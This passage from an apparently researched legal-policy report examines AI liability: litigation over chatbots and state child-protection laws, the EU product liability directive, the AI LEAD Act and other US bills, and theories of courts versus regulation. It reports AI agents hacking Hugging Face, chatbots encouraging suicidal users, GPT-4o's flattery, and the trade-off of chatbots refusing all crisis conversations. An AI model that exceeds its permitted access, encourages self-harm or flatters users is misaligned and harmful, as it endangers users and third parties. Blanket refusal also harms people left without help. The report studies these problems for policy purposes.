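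NetChoice called the ruling a major victory, while Common Sense Media's *Statement on NetChoice v. Bonta Ruling* (2026) called it "a huge win for California kids and families". California won the broader argument but lost some of the rules that would have most changed how companies treat children. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity*, legislators could repair those rules by deleting the vague words and keeping the substance, and newer design codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina do not use those words. States Newsroom's *Social media companies challenge SC law requiring protections for young users* (2026) reported that South Carolina was still sued days after its law was signed.

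California may still not enforce the revived parts of its law soon. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the state had agreed to delay enforcement during an earlier stage of the case and might do so again.

### Age checks after Paxton

In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Court reasoned that states' long-standing power to keep such material from children includes the power to require proof of age, and that the burden on adults was incidental. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which the law passed. Three justices dissented, arguing that strict scrutiny should apply because adults have a right to see the material.

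Paxton's reasoning does not extend easily to social media or chatbots, because most of what children read there is speech they have a right to receive. In the Design Code case, NetChoice cited Paxton to argue that age estimation always burdens speech. The Ninth Circuit answered that the Texas law made people prove their age before seeing anything, while California's did not.

Other courts have ruled both for and against the states. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, sided with Ohio over a law requiring parental consent for children under 16 to use social media. Masnick, in *Netchoice stories*, criticises the decision as a product of "moral panic" and a consequence of Paxton. But according to NetChoice, a federal judge permanently blocked an Arkansas law on age checks and parental consent in March 2025. In February 2026 a Virginia judge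 ruled against a one-hour daily limit on social media for children under 16, a decision that NetChoice (2026) cites in its complaint against a Nebraska law.

Limits on design have done better in court. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to block most of California's SB 976, which restricts personalised feeds for minors. NetChoice had not shown that such feeds are protected speech, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* reports. Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025) adds that a trade association may also struggle to show it can sue for its members. Some large companies have since sued over the law themselves. The Ninth Circuit did block a rule requiring like counts to be hidden by default, because it singled out particular content. Meta agreed to the same restriction in its 2026 settlement with the states.

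### Which duties in chatbot laws look vulnerable

Trade associations also often challenge state-written warnings. A federal judge in Colorado blocked one for young social media users in 2025, and the state has appealed, according to NetChoice's (2026) complaint against a similar Minnesota law. NetChoice is also challenging California's warning law (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*) and sued New York over its version in November (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*).

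The table sets the main rulings beside the chatbot duties they could affect.

| Feature of a child-protection law | Result so far | Similar duty in California's chatbot laws |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on children's exposure to harmful content | Blocked in California | Risk assessment before release |
| Bans that depend on vague ideas of harm | Blocked in California | Ban on disproportionate flattery |
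| Health warnings written by the state | Blocked in Colorado | Notice that chatbots may not suit some minors |
| Daily time limits | Blocked in Virginia | Two hours a day by default |
| Age estimation, or child protections for everyone | Block lifted in California | The same choice |
| Limits on personalised feeds | Mostly left in force in California | Memory off by default |

No prominent report of a suit against a companion-chatbot law had appeared by early December 2026, though someone may have filed one unnoticed. The nearest case is xAI's pending challenge to Minnesota's "nudification" ban, which concerns image tools (ABC News, *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology*, 2026). Companies may also prefer to influence chatbot bills before they pass. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology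 companies are trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

A challenger to a companion-chatbot law would have an advantage that NetChoice lacked, because such a law covers a much smaller group of products, all of which produce text or speech. The Design Code covered so many kinds of business that NetChoice could not show how the law affected them all. If judges decide that chatbot output is protected speech, a facial challenge will be much easier to prove.

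The requirement to disclose that a chatbot is AI would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, because the disclosure is a short, accurate statement about the company's own product, unlike a health warning on which experts disagree. The suicide protocol is more vulnerable because it singles out content by subject. A challenger could demand strict scrutiny and argue that companies will block novels and honest conversations about grief to be safe. California could answer that preventing suicide is a compelling interest and that a referral adds information without removing any. That is a good defence of the referral, but a weaker one of the broader duty to prevent "suicidal ideation" content.

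Adam's Law has some clear risks. Nobody can say exactly when praise becomes "disproportionate to the context" or when a kind reply starts to encourage "reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support", and a lonely 15-year-old would judge both very differently from a cautious company lawyer. The ban on simulating romantic interest in a child is easier to apply, but it also restricts what a chatbot may write.

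Other parts of the law avoid problems that the Ninth Circuit had identified six months earlier. Companies must assess emotional harms only if they are severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child", so one user's hurt feelings would not be enough. A company can also avoid checking ages by giving every user the children's protections, but it would then have to limit adults to two hours a day until it knew they were not children.

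The risk assessment is harder to defend because it resembles the reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked in 2024. California could argue that those reports concerned the material on a service, much of it written by other people, while a chatbot company would be testing its own product. That argument depends on a judge treating a chatbot's replies more as product behaviour than as speech, a question no appeals court has decided.

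If a judge blocked the assessment or the flattery rule, the rest of Adam's Law would probably stand. Legislators included a severability clause, which the Design Code lacked, and California courts presume that a law with such a clause can stand without its invalid provisions. The crisis protocol and the time limits could therefore take effect in July 2027 while lawyers argued over the blocked rules.

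## Statutes that tell courts how to judge AI harm

California's chatbot laws require companies to install particular safeguards. A legislature can instead leave the safeguards to companies and write the rules courts use to decide who pays for an injury. The European Union has done this for software, and some members of the US Congress want to do it for AI. Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits.

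### Europe's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. A victim must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness. The directive covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The EU corrected this date in May because the original, December 9, left products launched that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones.

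A directive binds governments, so each of the 27 member states has to pass its own law by December 9 to carry this one out. In early December, it was unclear how many would be on time. In a country that is late, a victim cannot sue a private company under the directive itself. She would have to sue under the old national law, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

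Suppose a company launches a chatbot in France in February 2027, after France has passed its law. For months, a 15-year-old tells the chatbot that she wants to die, and it encourages her. She survives a suicide attempt with lasting injuries and sues.

| Issue | Under the directive | What an American plaintiff would still have to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Software is a product | That a chatbot is a product and not a service |
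| Suppliers | Makers of defective components are liable too, as are importers of foreign products | That a company like Google supplied a component |
| Harm | Includes medically recognised psychological harm | In some states, that she can recover for psychological harm alone |
| Evidence | The company must disclose relevant evidence once her claim is plausible | That her claims are legally sound, if the company moves to dismiss them before discovery |
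| Defect | The product lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect | Which of two tests applies, and often that a safer design was feasible |
| Causation | Presumed if the product is defective and the harm is typical of such a defect | That she would probably not have been hurt if the chatbot had replied differently |
| Terms of use | Cannot limit liability to the victim | That the terms do not bind her |
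| Speech | No special defence | That neither the First Amendment nor Section 230 blocks the claim |

The French plaintiff would still have to win one argument about what counts as a product. According to the recitals, the explanatory text that opens the European Union directive, software is a product even when people use it over the internet, but information is not. An Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was not part of the physical newspaper.

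The chatbot company would argue that its replies are information, like the column. The girl's lawyers would answer that she is suing over the software that wrote the replies, much as Megan Garcia's lawyers did in Florida. No court has decided the point, but the girl's lawyers have the better argument, because the directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release, and a chatbot shows that ability mainly in what it writes.

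The rules on proof help her most. A court must presume a defect if the company withholds evidence it has to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. Otherwise, the court must still presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or the causal link is likely, so she doesn't have to explain how the model works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

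The last presumption helps more in some countries than in others. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so a plaintiff who shows that a defect is likely has nearly won anyway. German judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, which is much harder when nobody can trace a reply to a design choice.

The directive's presumption about causation could change the result of a case like Raine v. OpenAI. OpenAI points to Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, and in California his parents lose if jurors find the evidence evenly balanced. Under the directive, once his parents had proved a defect in the suicide safeguards, OpenAI would have to show that the defect did not cause his death. A court could still reduce the award for the victim's own fault, but not because someone else, such as a gunman, also contributed to the harm.

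The company could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence is narrower for chatbots than for most products because the relevant period lasts as long as the developer controls the product. A developer that learned of a dangerous flaw six months after launch, and could have fixed it with an update, could not use the defence on the ground that the flaw was unknown at launch.

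European awards are much smaller, though. The directive provides no punitive damages and leaves compensation for grief to national law. German courts typically award a bereaved relative about €10,000, while the jury in the Tesla case set $59 million in compensation for one victim's family and estate. A company that cares only about money would therefore worry more about a Californian jury, even though a European plaintiff is more likely to win.

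The directive also does not cover damage to reputation, discrimination by hiring software, or a company's failure to report a violent user, since none of these is an injury caused by a defective product. A second directive, the proposed AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of these. It set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for claims based on fault, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, so those claims remain under 27 different national laws.

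### The AI LEAD Act

The closest American equivalent is the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on September 29. It would make every AI system a "covered product" and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue the system's developer in federal court. The definition is so broad that it might include a spreadsheet that ranks loan applicants.

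A plaintiff could win by proving that the developer was careless in designing the product, that it was careless in its warnings, that the product did not live up to an express promise, or that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous. Only the last of these is a strict liability claim.

The bill would settle several disputes in the ChatGPT cases. It counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, so OpenAI could not avoid a design claim by showing that nobody intended GPT-4o to flatter people. It presumes that a danger is not obvious to a user under 18. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive users' rights. The bill also covers financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, all of which go beyond the European rules.

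The bill is less clear about what makes a chatbot defective. For a claim of careless design, the plaintiff must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". For strict liability, the bill neither imposes that requirement nor defines a "defective condition". Plaintiffs would naturally choose strict liability, and judges would have to invent the test. The sponsors also wrote that their bill works "without implicating expressive speech", but that statement would not bind a court deciding a First Amendment challenge. Companies could still raise Section 230 as a defence, because the bill doesn't mention it.

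State law would still apply unless it conflicted with the bill, and states could offer stronger protection. The Raines could therefore keep the advantage of California's risk-utility test in their state claims.

They could also bring a federal claim, because the bill covers any suit filed after it becomes law, even over an earlier injury. Their present suit was filed too early, but they would have four years from discovering the harm and its cause to file another. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that covering earlier injuries raises due-process concerns. The Supreme Court allowed something similar in 1976, when it upheld a law that made coal companies compensate miners who already had black lung disease. In 1998, however, it blocked Congress from charging a company for the health care of miners it had last employed in the 1960s. AI developers seem closer to the companies in the 1976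 case because they are still selling chatbots.

The bill would do little for the Tumbler Ridge families' claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because that claim is not about ChatGPT's design or warnings. The bill would better fit their claim that ChatGPT helped the attacker.

In a release from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, argues that product liability already covers everything from car brakes to aspirin and should cover AI too. Fairplay, which campaigns for children, supports the AI LEAD Act because it does not want legislators to repeat the mistakes they made with social media. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed the bill as "introduced" in August 2026.

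### Liability when an agent hacks

After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, senators turned to harm that no user had asked for. On September 30 Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue" agents, and around the same time he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as introduced, but Hawley's release, carried by Targeted News Service, uses only the word "announced", and *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) also treats the bill as a plan.

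*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes a US Senate bill on AI agent liability that would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute. An operator would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil suits, and state attorneys general could bring cases alongside the Justice Department.

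The developer test would address a weakness in the nonprofits' suit to freeze AI development, where the plaintiffs have trouble showing that anyone at OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. The evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated the July attack and about 700 had carried it out (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Under the test, a prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI should have known its models could hack and that its barriers were not good enough, but not that any person intended the attack. Showing that OpenAI should have known would be easy if it was testing its models' ability to hack. The prosecutor could not use the criminal provisions for the July attack itself, because the Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were not crimes at the time.

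The strictness of the final test is uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as covering "reckless" design. A company is reckless if it ignores a danger it knows about, and negligent if it merely should have known. Federal law rarely imposes prison for negligence, so a court would look hard for evidence that Congress intended it.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that state tort law is flexible enough to deal with AI but that hacking laws written for human criminals may fail because they require intent. He recommended letting victims sue developers under the anti-hacking statute, with strict liability for deaths and serious injuries. Under that rule, if an agent shut down a hospital's emergency room and a patient died, her family would not have to argue about what precautions were reasonable.

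Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. Senator Joni Ernst said the country "must continue to innovate". President Trump prefers the voluntary commitments that AI companies signed the day before the hearing, and called them "morally binding". The worry about China is partly justified, because an American court can collect damages far more easily from OpenAI than from a company in Beijing. The AI LEAD Act partly addresses this by requiring foreign developers to appoint an American agent who can receive lawsuits.

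Representative Lori Trahan, another Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Senators had also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). This duty would apply even if no one had been injured.

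### Shields and safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets conditions set in advance. The Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 includes a narrow one. A company can avoid liability under the law if it finds a violation through its own testing, or if it substantially follows the risk-management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the safe harbour doesn't stop an injured person from suing for negligence.

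A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would go much further. It would protect developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, if they had published safety reports and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. No suit now pending against OpenAI involves an event that large. OpenAI supported the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while keeping the technology available. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that a company should not escape liability by publishing documents.

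The bill's one real attraction is that a shield conditional on disclosure would offset companies' fear that plaintiffs will use their admissions against them. But the shield would excuse ordinary carelessness in the largest disasters, where liability is already too weak. A company could also publish a thorough plan and carry it out badly. If jurors could instead treat good disclosure as evidence of care, as the AI LEAD Act lets them treat compliance with safety rules, companies would keep some incentive to disclose without being guaranteed immunity.

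In June 2025, U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a more limited shield, the RISE Act. It would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve clients, provided the developer publishes technical details about the model. The idea is that a doctor can check the output and already owes the patient a duty of care. The bill doesn't cover a teenager using a chatbot alone, where no such professional is involved.

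### Preemption bills

Congress could also limit liability by displacing state law, which is called preemption. Supporters argue that developers cannot follow fifty sets of rules for one model. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump has issued an executive order against state AI laws, but supporters of preemption still need an act of Congress.

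The main attempt in 2026 was the Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan wrote with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would suspend state laws on AI *development* for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected to the 269-page draft. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

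California's laws on safety plans and training data would be most at risk, because they regulate how companies build models. Requirements for break reminders for children would have a better chance of surviving, because they concern how people use a finished chatbot.

The effect of any preemption bill on injury suits would depend on a few words in its text. In 2002 the Supreme Court let a widower sue over his wife's death from an unguarded propeller, even though a federal boating statute displaced any state "law or regulation" on safety equipment. The Court found that those words did not naturally include a damages claim. In 2008 it held that a medical device statute displacing state "requirements" blocked a suit by a patient injured when a catheter burst. It reasoned that a jury's verdict requires a manufacturer to change its product just as a regulation does.

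If Congress preempted state "requirements" on AI development, OpenAI could argue that the Raines can no longer challenge how it trained and tested GPT-4o. The states' deception claims would be safer from that argument because they concern advertising. Legislators could avoid the dispute by stating in the bill that injury suits may continue and specifying whether the bill applies to cases already filed.

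The White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress included a narrower limit, that states should not penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. If damages count as a penalty, this limit could end suits like those over the Florida State and Tumbler Ridge shootings without affecting the Raines' case.

### What the elections change

Congress passed nothing on AI liability before the November 2026 elections. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) described a weak measure on electricity costs as the only plausible AI legislation. Democrats then won control, and from January they will chair the committees that decide which bills get a hearing. All pending bills expire when the new Congress convenes on January 3, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The AI LEAD Act will lose its lead sponsor, Durbin, who is retiring.

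Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto as a reason for Democrats to settle for light regulation. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

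If Congress passes anything, it will probably pair a federal right to sue with limits on state law, because Democrats can now block preemption that offers victims nothing, and Trump can block new liability unless companies get something in return. Trahan has already drafted a version of each part. Plaintiffs who have already sued under state law would have the most at stake, because companies would have every reason to ask Congress to apply the limits to pending cases and exclude those cases from the new right.

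## Whether the cases add up to a coherent standard

The main cases are at very different stages. The last three rows of the table list challenges to state laws, and the others list claims against companies.

| Case | Duty asserted | Stage reached | Whom the result binds | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides v. Tesla | Design driver assistance safely and warn of its risks | $243 million verdict, on appeal | Tesla | Settled at least four similar suits |
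| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Design a chatbot app safely | Settlement, after most claims survived a motion to dismiss | The parties | Ended open-ended chat for minors |
| Raine and the other ChatGPT cases | Respond safely to users in crisis | Coordinated proceeding, no reported ruling on the claims | No one yet | Added parental controls and age estimates, withdrew GPT-4o |
| Walters v. OpenAI | Avoid false statements about people | Judgment for OpenAI | The parties | Nothing reported |
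| Tumbler Ridge and Florida State shootings | Warn of dangerous users | Requests to dismiss pending | No one yet on the duty | Stated a firmer policy on calling the police |
| Stalking case | Keep a dangerous user off ChatGPT | Temporary order | OpenAI, for about three weeks | Suspended one account |
| States v. Meta | Protect minors from compulsive use | Settlement | Meta, for ten years | Agreed to time limits and age checks |
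| Nine states v. OpenAI | Describe safety honestly, protect children's data | Complaints filed | No one yet | Said it had paused training its most capable models |
| Nonprofits v. five developers | Build nothing more capable | Complaint filed | No one yet | Nothing reported |
| Kohls v. Bonta | Keep deceptive election deepfakes offline or label them | Law struck down | State officials, towards three plaintiffs | Not a developer's duty |
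| xAI v. Bonta | Describe training data | Injunction refused, on appeal | Every covered developer, through the statute | xAI posted a short summary |
| xAI v. Weiser | Take care to prevent biased decisions | Enforcement paused by agreement | Colorado's attorney general | Nothing reported |

The lawsuits were at most part of the reason for many of these changes. No appeals court has yet decided how much care a chatbot developer owes, and the only duty in the table that binds a whole group of developers comes from a statute.

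To judge whether the cases amount to a standard, it helps to ask whether a developer can know its duty in advance, whether courts agree, whether the technical judgment is sound, whether the duties cover the most serious risks, and whether the public can correct mistakes.

### What a developer can know in advance

A developer that wants to obey the law before anyone sues can learn only a little from these cases. After the Character.AI ruling, the lawyer Lena Kempe advised companies in *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) to stress-test their models for harmful output, keep the results, tell users clearly that they are talking to AI, and watch how business customers use the technology. The advice is sensible, but Judge Conway required none of these steps.

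A company can't even be sure that keeping its test results will help. Kempe calls them a crucial defence, but *USA Trends and Developments* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026) describes how plaintiffs' lawyers could use the same kind of record against it. In the paper's hypothetical case, a company's own data show that people use its app less when safeguards are visible, and the lawyers tell jurors that the company didn't have to design the app that way. Test results are evidence of care if the company acted on them, but otherwise they show that it knew about the danger.

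Following common industry practice doesn't guarantee protection from liability either. In 1928 two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings off New Jersey and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses the same principle to argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force, since courts look at reasonable practice and not just common practice. But the standards are vague. In a passage quoted in his *AI Malpractice* (2024), law professor Bryan Choi writes that much of the federal government's voluntary framework for AI risk "remains underdetermined".

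The duty also changes as companies learn more. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that a harm nobody could foresee one year may be foreseeable the next. A developer can still reasonably guess that jurors will punish a company that ignored its own software's warnings about a user, or that told parents a chatbot was safe after its tests had shown otherwise. But such guesses cover only the worst conduct, and an engineer can't use them to decide how many long conversations to test before a release.

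### Where courts disagree

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), finds that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. A Missouri appeals court decided in 2025 that Lyft's app is one. In 2023 a federal judge in California treated some features of social media platforms as products, while Judge Kuhl, in a state court in Los Angeles, held that the platforms were not.

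The disagreement has mattered less than one might expect, since Kaley won against Meta and YouTube on negligence alone. A developer would have to defend its choices under either approach, though in some states a plaintiff's case is easier to prove under product law.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, explains in Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026) why the line between negligence and product claims is hard to draw. Early social media rulings treated complaints about content as negligence claims and complaints about how a platform delivers it as product claims. That doesn't work for a language model, because everything it produces is information. Geistfeld reasons that product law has dealt with physical objects because a manufacturer's safety decisions are built into the object, so a court can judge it without examining the manufacturer's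 conduct. That reasoning could cover a trained model, but someone still has to define which kinds of information count as a product. Geistfeld's first attempt got a lukewarm reception from his advisers.

Courts can be coherent without applying one rule to all AI. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), argue that negligence, product liability, strict liability and special statutes should each govern different uses and harms. A court could then treat a self-driving car differently from a chatbot that gives bad advice. But courts would have to agree on which rule covers which use, and today two courts could apply different rules to the same reply from the same chatbot.

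Appeals courts normally resolve such conflicts, but a settlement, like those over Character.AI, ends the case before they can rule. Law Week Colorado's *Courts consider* also reports that several AI cases filed in Colorado were resolved quickly. Each family had good reasons to settle, but the next family has to argue the same points again.

### Fuller's argument against courts

The best-known argument against letting judges decide such matters comes from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who first circulated it at Harvard in 1957. *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (Fuller, 1978) distinguishes courts from legislatures and markets by how the people affected take part, which in court is by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. Fuller thought this worked badly for "polycentric" problems, in which every part depends on the others, as in a spider's web, where a pull on one strand changes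 the tension in all the rest. He gave the example of a collector who left her paintings to two museums in equal shares. Nobody could argue sensibly about the Renoir alone, because the museum that got it might want the Cézanne less.

Fuller also imagined a court that finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. Nothing distinguishes that crossing from the others, so the ruling implies that the railway should build underpasses along the whole line. But blasting accidents during construction might kill more people than the crossings would have. A suit between one injured person and the railway gives the court no good way to consider that risk.

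Henderson's *Judicial Review of Manufacturers' Conscious Design Choices* (1973) applied Fuller's argument to products. An engineer who strengthens a car's frame also changes its weight, price and fuel use, so a court can't sensibly judge the frame by itself. Henderson thought courts could deal with a design that failed to do what its maker intended, but could not judge a deliberate trade-off unless someone else had already set a standard.

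Part of the ChatGPT case avoids Henderson's objection. OpenAI's own rules prohibited the model from encouraging self-harm, so jurors can compare its replies with those rules without redesigning the chatbot. Deciding how often a chatbot should refuse to talk to people in distress is harder, because refusing protects some of them but leaves others without help.

Suppose 100,000 people in distress confide in a chatbot each year, and its replies contribute to 20 suicides and prevent 50. The company could end all these conversations at the first sign of danger, or it could adopt a narrower safeguard that withholds information about suicide methods and brings in a human counsellor when someone reports an attempt.

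| Design | Deaths it contributes to | Deaths it prevents | Lives saved on balance | Damages at $5 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present design | 20 | 50 | 30 | $100 million |
| End every such conversation | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Narrower safeguard | 8 | 45 | 37 | $40 million |

The narrower safeguard saves the most lives. But only the families of the 20 who died have a reason to sue, and a mother whose son died after an encouraging reply will naturally say that the chatbot should have stopped talking to him. She may be right about her son, but a company that ended all such conversations would lose the 30 lives a year it now saves on balance.

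Existing law does not make the company pay for every death its replies contributed to. If it did, ending all the conversations would be the company's cheapest choice and the worst one for users. Even under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to prove a defect, and under the risk-utility test the company can tell jurors about the people it helps. If the mother proposed the narrower safeguard, jurors who believed these figures should find for her, and the company would have a good reason to adopt that safeguard. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter rules partly because it lets courts count benefits to people outside the case.

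No one has reliable figures on how many deaths chatbots prevent. Jurors would hear a lot about one death and little about the people the chatbot had helped. Different juries could also make contradictory demands. One might blame a company for continuing a conversation, and another might blame it for cutting off a user who then killed himself.

Fuller's argument is weaker when a court awards only damages, because the company still chooses the design and can consider all its users. It applies much more strongly to an injunction like the one the Raines want, which would make ChatGPT end every conversation about suicide methods. Fuller conceded that almost every lawsuit has some polycentric elements, and that judges willing to reinterpret precedents can adjust the law as new problems appear. Judge Schulman could also help by hearing evidence about ChatGPT's users as a whole, since he has all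 the coordinated cases.

Not everyone who wants firm rules in place of lawsuits is worried that design choices are too interdependent for courts to judge. *In Defense of Process*, a reply to a later article by Henderson, doubts that this "rather philosophical issue" was what moved legislators to seek more specific design standards. The same doubt is reasonable today when a company asks for a uniform AI standard that would also protect it from being sued.

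### Who can judge the engineering

Jurors are not engineers, and they decide after the harm has happened. Fathom, an AI policy group, sympathises with the juror who must decide which safety tests were reasonable ten years earlier. Ulmer and colleagues, whose law firm defends companies, warn that jurors "substitute hindsight for engineering judgement". The concern is fair, though jurors face the same problem in cases about medicines and aircraft.

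In AI cases, independent experts are hard to find. Many outside evaluators used to work for the companies they evaluate, and Ramakrishnan suspects that many still own shares in them. They also depend on those companies for access to models. Academics, too, have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. A family's lawyers could therefore obtain every relevant document and still have trouble finding someone to explain them. In Walters, OpenAI won partly because the plaintiff offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently.

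The opacity of the models is probably less of an obstacle. Geistfeld argues that courts often don't need to look inside a model any more than they need to look inside a driver's brain. When an AI agent does a job that a person used to do, such as negotiating a sale, jurors could ask whether it behaved as a careful person would have. That comparison doesn't help with abilities that no person has, or with a choice between two ways of training a model.

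### What lawsuits can find out

Courts can force a company to produce its records, as in the Tesla and Tumbler Ridge cases. A legislature can demand documents too, but it rarely investigates a single death as closely as a court does. Ramakrishnan cites research that found private lawsuits played a direct part in starting car recalls, and other studies that found damage to a company's reputation deterred it more than the money it might lose.

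Discovery is a limited source of public knowledge. Much of the material can stay confidential, and a settlement may end the search. Lawyers also look for what went wrong for their client, so they may learn exactly how a safeguard failed once but not how often it fails.

Courts also act without waiting for a statute. Megan Garcia sued 13 months before New York's chatbot law took effect. Geistfeld recalls that, after ChatGPT came out, the Carnegie Foundation and the RAND Corporation held a conference in Palo Alto because they worried that the AI industry was waiting for Washington to regulate it. He and other specialists in injury law were there to tell people from the industry that they could already be sued.

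Judges can improve a rule as cases accumulate. By Geistfeld's estimate, strict product liability took up about 14 pages in the Restatement that introduced it. When lawyers restated that part of the law in the 1990s, it took up more than 300. But that growth took about three decades, while OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o less than two years after releasing it. A court may well decide whether that model was defective long after its withdrawal.

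### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published as an article in 1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared liability, which makes a company pay after an injury, with regulation, which sets rules beforehand. He identified four factors that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

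OpenAI knows far more than any agency about how ChatGPT behaves and what a safeguard would cost. This is a reason to prefer liability to regulation for chatbot harm, because liability leaves the choice of safeguard to the company. Companies differ, however, in their ability to pay damages. OpenAI could survive an award the size of the Tesla verdict, but Character Technologies went bankrupt.

Some harms are more likely to lead to a lawsuit than others. Chat logs make it easier to link a death to a chatbot than to link a cancer to a chemical, but many relatives will never look at the logs. People with smaller losses have little reason to hire a lawyer, and some can't sue for negligence at all. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a chatbot that has highly sexual conversations with a child. Negligence law seldom covers purely emotional harm, so the child may have no claim even if the developer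 was careless.

Liability usually costs less to run than regulation because courts act only after someone has been hurt, while inspectors have to check every company. That advantage shrinks when dozens of families each have to prove the same defect. Checking whether a chatbot follows a rule to refer suicidal users to a crisis line would cost less. On the whole, Shavell's factors support liability as the main control on the large chatbot companies, with a few simple rules for basic safeguards and for companies too small to pay damages.

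Catastrophic harm is different because nobody understands the risks well, even though developers still know more than officials. Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages companies from studying those risks. A company that investigates a danger creates evidence that it knew of the danger, which could support punitive damages. A regulator could require the research and compare results from several developers.

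No developer could pay for the largest disasters. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule reduces this problem. In his example, a company worth $5 billion runs a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of harm and can buy one of three levels of protection.

| Protection | Its cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus expected liability, if the company always pays | Cost plus expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
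| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

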